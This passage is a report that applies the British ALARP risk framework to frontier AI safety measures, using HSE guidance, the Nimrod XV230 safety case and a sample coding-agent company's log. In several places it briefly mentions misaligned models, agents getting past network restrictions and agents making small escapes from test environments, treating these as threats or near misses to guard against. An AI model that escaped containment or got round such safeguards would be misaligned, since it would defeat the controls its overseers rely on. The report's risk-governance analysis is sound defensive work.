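A developer can sometimes decide without knowing the probability by working backwards from the cost. By the rearranged formula, it may refuse a measure only if the cut in yearly probability is smaller than *C* / (*F* × *N* × *V*). For the coding company's £1 million command checks and a failure that would kill 1,000 people, this threshold is 1 in 20,000. If every plausible estimate of the cut is larger, the company should adopt the checks, and if every plausible estimate is smaller, it can refuse them. If some estimates are above the threshold and others below, it needs another method.

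| Method | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Good practice | Whether to take a precaution that an accepted standard covers | What to do about hazards that no standard covers |
| Layered safeguards | Whether a single failure or trick could cause a catastrophe | How many layers are enough |
| Ranking by effect per pound | Which measure against a given threat to take first | Where to stop |
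| Not proceeding | What to do when nobody can trust the available controls | Which safeguards to use if the activity does go ahead |

Relying on **good practice** requires the least information. HSE expects duty holders to follow it "irrespective of specific risk estimates" and normally at all times, so a machine must have its guard even if it runs only briefly. Similarly, a developer couldn't justify skipping containment by saying that a test would last only two days. HSE points out that a stricter rule, requiring the best existing controls in all circumstances, would make furniture makers use technology designed to keep medicine factories clinically clean. Frontier AI has so little settled good practice that relying on it can decide only a few cases.

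**Layered safeguards** protect against the failure of any one of them. HSE's withdrawn guidance allowed operators to use "strength in depth" arguments to explain why they had refused a further measure. These arguments depend on the layers failing separately. If three safeguards each stop 90% of attacks, 1 attack in 1,000 gets through when they fail independently, but 1 in 10 gets through when the same attacks defeat all three. Three filters trained on the same examples may well share a weakness, whereas a filter, a restricted network and a person who approves risky actions are less likely to. A developer can check for shared weaknesses by asking red-teamers to attack all the layers together.

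A developer can rank measures by their effect per pound even when the probability of an attack, *p*, is unknown. This approach has a history in dam safety, where *ALARP Evaluation* (Bowles, 2003) used cost-effectiveness together with disproportion to justify reducing risk. A measure that stops a share *e* of attacks prevents *p* × *e* × *N* deaths a year. When two measures address the same threat, *p* and *N* are the same for both and cancel out, so the developer only has to compare *e*/*C*.

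Suppose one filter stops 60% of simulated attacks for £1 million and another stops 80% for £4 million. The cheaper filter stops three times as many attacks per pound, so the developer should start there. If the second filter then stops 80% of the remaining attacks, it stops another 32% of the original attacks. The developer can't tell from a ranking by attacks stopped per pound whether that is worth £4 million. The developer also can't use the ranking to compare a measure against hackers with one against a misaligned model without some idea of which threat is more likely.

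Even a rough ranking of risks can be useful. In 1993, HSE studied a fair in Pinner that drew about 50,000 people into a few narrow streets each year. The assessors watched the fair, compared it with similar events and ranked the risks on a five-point scale from "very low" to "very high". They found that simple changes to the layout and organisation could remove some hazards and greatly reduce others, and a year later crowd safety had significantly improved. AI developers can similarly watch for smaller failures, such as agents getting past a network restriction, although they can't watch the catastrophe they fear.

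**Not proceeding** is rare in British safety law. HSE considers a ban when it can't find a control that anyone could trust to work, or when society won't accept the risk even though experts think the controls are adequate. In 1967, Britain banned 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that is very difficult to contain. HSE can also reject one design without rejecting the whole technology. It would not license a reactor of the type used at Chernobyl, because under certain conditions the nuclear reaction could run out of control. Similarly, an AI developer could stop building a type of model whose reasoning nobody could read and keep building others.

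ALARP can't settle whether society should take a risk of this size. When HSE examined nuclear power stations, it considered only the safeguards and left Parliament to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the risks. An AI company can decide on its own not to build a model that might kill everyone. If it wants to build one, an ALARP demonstration can cover the safeguards, but under the nuclear precedent Parliament would decide whether to take the risk.

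## Reviewing a claim that nothing more is reasonably practicable

An ALARP demonstration can look thorough even if nobody seriously searched for further measures, so a reviewer has to check the work behind it. The safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, shows what can happen without that check.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board. The crew couldn't put the fire out because it began in a part of the fuselage that they couldn't reach and that had no automatic extinguishers.

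The defence secretary asked the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. According to the Society of Petroleum Engineers, the duct ran close to fuel pipes with many couplings that could leak, and through the bottom of a bay where fuel could collect. Manufacturers had created the danger in stages, fitting the duct in about 1969, extending the hot-air system in about 1979 and adding permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

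The safety case was the best opportunity to find these flaws. Between 2001 and 2005, BAE Systems did the first two phases of the work, a Ministry of Defence project team did the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. Many of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they came to treat the safety case as paperwork.

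BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", often with only a vague recommendation for further work. The fire hazard from the duct, numbered H73, was both open and unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified. The project team then classed H73 as "Tolerable". Army Technology reports that the team's leader later said the team had graded an explosion in that bay as "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

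Under HSE's framework, calling a risk tolerable should have started a search for ways to reduce it, but the project team used the word to close the entry. A hot-air duct had also recently ruptured on another Nimrod, in November 2004, and Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a wake-up call.

The review called the safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool", according to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*. Haddon-Cave's speech to the oil and gas industry, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), listed the faults he had found in safety cases more generally, including excessive length, obscure language, routine outsourcing and too little input from the people who operated the equipment. He wanted the armed forces to write short "risk cases" themselves instead. The government accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations, but Feakins and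 colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence reviewed risk cases and rejected them.

A frontier developer makes the Nimrod assumption if it treats the uneventful release of earlier models as proof that the next one is safe, and its record is much shorter than the Nimrod's. But reviewers can also be too strict. A coroner recommended grounding the Nimrod fleet until certain repairs were complete, and Haddon-Cave wrote that the recommendation rested on a misunderstanding of ALARP. Identifying a missing measure doesn't prove that the activity has to stop.

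### Faults that show in the text

HSE's *Good practice and pitfalls in risk assessment* contrasts poor risk assessments with good ones in 26 case studies. A reviewer can spot several common faults in an ALARP demonstration without inside knowledge.

**Listing measures after the decision.** The dates in a developer's log can show that it listed safety measures only after deciding to launch. Suppose a developer announces in May that its new agent will go on sale on 1 June. Its log has ten entries, all dated 28 May, and the developer rejected every measure because it would delay the launch. The reviewer should ask for earlier drafts and meeting notes. A company that really compared its options will usually have adopted some of them, and its records will show the design changing as a result.

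**Bundling.** A developer can make cheap measures look too expensive by costing them together with a dear one. The sign is a package with a single price. Here the coding company, whose ceiling for removing the whole hospital risk was £2 million a year, considers three measures that each remove a separate part of that risk:

| Measure | Yearly cost | Share of the risk removed | Spending ceiling | May the company refuse? |
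|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves any use of administrator passwords | £100,000 | 30% | £600,000 | No |
| Passwords given to the agent expire after an hour | £200,000 | 20% | £400,000 | No |
| The agent runs in a separate data centre | £3 million | 20% | £400,000 | Yes |
| All three as a package | £3.3 million | 70% | £1.4 million | Yes |

HSE expects duty holders to compare each option with the present situation, which would separate the two cheap measures from the data centre.

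But some measures affect each other. Oil & Gas UK's *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014), from the industry's trade body, describes a simple, cheap option and a complex one that reduces risk more. The complex option may be reasonably practicable by itself but not once the cheap one is in place. If the coding company's network gateway removed 60% of its risk, the spending ceiling for removing the rest would be £800,000, and the company could refuse the £1 million command checks. If the gateway removed only 30%, the ceiling would be £1.4 million, and the company would have to adopt the checks if they removed three-quarters of the remaining risk. The reviewer therefore needs good evidence of how much risk the gateway removes.

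A developer could adopt a weak measure first so that a stronger one no longer looks worthwhile. The reviewer should therefore check that the developer compared both measures from the same starting point.

**Splitting the risk.** A long list of small risks with no total is a warning sign. Suppose the coding company divides its 1 in 10,000 yearly risk equally among ten types of customer. A monitoring system that covers all of them costs £1 million a year and removes 80% of the risk. If the company assesses each type separately, the ceiling is £160,000 and it rejects the system every time. The ceiling for the whole risk is £1.6 million, so the company should have adopted the system. HSE tells duty holders to consider the full picture rather than look at hazards in isolation, one location at a time or "in a slice of time".

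**Unsupported costs.** The reviewer should be suspicious of a round figure with no source or range, or a percentage of an unstated total. HSE expects duty holders to justify their figures and to exclude "gold plating", meaning anything more elaborate than the measure needs. For example, a developer says that having people check its agent's actions would cost £5 million a year. The reviewer asks for the workings and finds that the developer has priced senior engineers checking every action around the clock, although the proposal covered only file deletions.

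Risk estimates need sources too. Oil & Gas UK warns against using generic data for ageing equipment with known problems. Similarly, a developer shouldn't take a filter's success rate from tests on somebody else's model.

A developer's reason for rejecting a safety measure may be out of date if it has no review date or relies on test results from a model the developer no longer sells. If a developer has copied its 2025 reason for rejecting a filter into its 2026 log, the reviewer should ask whether the filter has become cheaper.

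### Reverse ALARP

Reverse ALARP means using the cost of restoring a safeguard as a reason to do without it. Oil & Gas UK gives the example of an installation near the end of its life where a safety measure has stopped working. The operator argues that repairing it would cost grossly more than the benefit over the few years remaining. Oil & Gas UK rejects this argument because the operator installed the measure in the first place, so repairing or reinstalling it must be good practice, and duty holders can't use cost to avoid good practice.

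The operator may leave the measure out if the original reason for it has gone, for instance because the hazard no longer exists. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a note that HSE has since withdrawn, similarly treated relaxing a control as exceptional. Its examples were new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than people thought, and a large fall in the number of people at risk.

Suppose a developer moves an old model to new servers and its misuse filter stops working. Fixing the filter would take a month, and the developer plans to retire the model in three months. It logs the fix as a "further measure" that it rejected because of its cost. This is reverse ALARP, because the developer started its comparison from after the safeguard disappeared. To detect this, the reviewer needs a list of every safeguard on the previous version, with an explanation for each one that is gone.

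Applying this rule strictly to AI could make developers less willing to try new safeguards, because many are experimental and a developer could never remove one that turned out not to work. HSE lets duty holders change their controls, provided that risk stays as low as reasonably practicable. A developer could label a new safeguard as a trial and write down in advance what result would justify keeping it. It could then remove the safeguard if it failed the trial, but not if it worked and later became inconvenient.

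### What the reviewer needs

The reviewer should list further measures before reading the developer's list. Under the withdrawn HSE note, inspectors were to accept that the risk was ALARP if neither they nor the operator could identify another measure that looked reasonable. By that test, a reviewer who knows little about AI could pass almost anything. The note called for a team effort, and for face-to-face discussions with the duty holder whenever an accident could kill many people.

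The reviewer then needs the complete log, including the confidential parts, and the evidence behind each estimate. Access to the model would also help, because the reviewer could test whether a rejected safeguard works better than the developer says. The person who accepted the residual risk should be available to answer questions.

HSE's rules of thumb for the disproportion factor can save time. A reviewer can quickly reject a developer's refusal to adopt a safety measure if the measure costs less than twice its benefit, and will rarely need long to review the refusal if it costs a thousand times its benefit. Most of the work is on the cases in between, especially as HSE's withdrawn note warns that estimates of accident frequency may be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

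QinetiQ's part in the Nimrod case shows that calling an adviser independent isn't enough. QinetiQ never clarified its role and sent someone who hadn't been adequately briefed to a critical meeting. A developer should agree the reviewer's role in writing, give the reviewer enough time to read everything, and pay the same fee whatever the conclusion. The reviewer must also be free to refuse to sign and to say so publicly.

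The developer can't leave the thinking to the reviewer either. Haddon-Cave criticised the Ministry of Defence for relaxing once it had outsourced the Nimrod safety case to the manufacturer. The engineers who work on a model should write its log, because they are most likely to know which precautions they left out.

### What the developer could publish

Haddon-Cave compared a good safety case to the Pompidou Centre in Paris, which has its pipes and ducts on the outside. An AI developer can't show everything, because attackers would read it too, but it could publish a short entry for each measure. One for the coding company might read:

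- **Measure:** check the agent's commands before they run.
- **Decision:** adopted for commands that reach other computers, refused for the rest.
- **Cost of the refused part:** £500,000 to £1 million a year.
- **Share of the total risk it would remove:** under 10%.
- **Accepted by:** the chief executive, 3 March.
- **Next review:** September, or after any intrusion.

The confidential version would add the simulated attacks, which of them got through, and the settings that trigger an alarm. But an attacker could learn even from the public version that some commands go unchecked. If the reviewer agrees that this would help an attacker, the company could withhold the entry until it retires the agent. The reviewer should then state publicly how many entries the company withheld and whether the rest give a fair picture.

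### Who could review it now

The Commons committee found that nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims. Until a regulator has the power to make a developer demonstrate that risk is as low as reasonably practicable, the developer has to invite its own reviewers.

The AI Security Institute has the technical knowledge and doesn't sell models, but it has no regulatory powers. METR has already recommended ways to reduce risk in its review of part of an Anthropic report. A safety engineer from the nuclear or offshore industry would be used to testing companies' refusals to adopt safety measures because of cost, but might not be able to judge the evidence about AI. For now, the best arrangement is probably a joint review by such an engineer and either the Institute or METR.

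The objectors in OpenAI's system of objection reports and vetoes can see the work from inside, but they depend on the company for their jobs. Customers can influence the company through what they buy. A group of hospitals, for example, could refuse to buy the coding agent unless an outside reviewer had seen the log.

### When to reopen the claim

HSE's withdrawn note describes a continuing duty to review risks and possible measures as circumstances, technology and knowledge change. A developer can make this easier by writing down in advance what would reopen each refusal:

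- **A new capability.** If tests showed that the coding agent's risk was 1 in 5,000 a year instead of 1 in 10,000, the ceiling for removing all of it would double to £4 million.
- **An incident.** This includes near misses and incidents at other companies. Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and people had come to see the leaks as normal. A developer could similarly get used to agents making small escapes from their test environments.
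- **A cheaper safeguard.** The company refused to retrain its agent at a cost of £10 million a year. It could commit to reconsidering if the cost fell to £2 million, or to £1 million if retraining would remove only half the risk.
- **A rival's better practice.** If a rival starts using a safeguard that the developer refused as unproven, the developer needs a new reason and may have to revise its estimate of the cost.
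- **A change in use.** The RAF flew its Nimrods more heavily from the late 1990s and repeatedly postponed their retirement. If a developer sells a model for four years instead of two, it has twice as long to spread a one-off cost, so a measure it refused at first may become reasonably practicable.

### A checklist for the sample log

The coding company can't yet claim that nothing more is reasonably practicable. It could fix some of the problems in a day by dating its log entries and setting up a way for outsiders to report incidents. Measuring how many attacks the command checks would stop will take longer, but the company needs that result to decide whether it can reject the checks. The table covers both the sample log and the cost calculations that followed it.

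| Check | What the reviewer looks for | Result for the coding company |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Entries that predate the decision to release | Unclear: the entries have no dates |
| Open entries | A decision and a reason for every measure | Fail: no decision yet on delay, staged release or command checks |
| Missing measures | Nothing important on the reviewer's own list that the log lacks | Fail: no channel for outsiders to report incidents |
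| Good practice | Every accepted precaution in place, or an equally good alternative | Provisional pass: the company still has to install the gateway or match it |
| Bundling | A separate cost and benefit for each measure | Fail: the company combined the three-month delay with fixes it might be able to make without waiting |
| Partial versions | A cost for using the measure only where risk is highest | Fail: the company costed checks on every command, but not on the riskiest ones alone |
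| Splitting | One total that includes every kind of harm | Fail: the calculations include only deaths from a hospital failure |
| Reverse ALARP | A reason for every safeguard removed since the last version | Unclear: no list of earlier safeguards |
| Sources | Evidence for each cost and each reduction in risk | Fail: no source for the £20 million retraining cost and no test of the command checks |
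| Acceptance | A named person with the power to stop the release | Incomplete: the chief executive has that power but has not signed |
| Reopening | Events and dates that trigger a new review | Fail: none recorded for any of the refusals |
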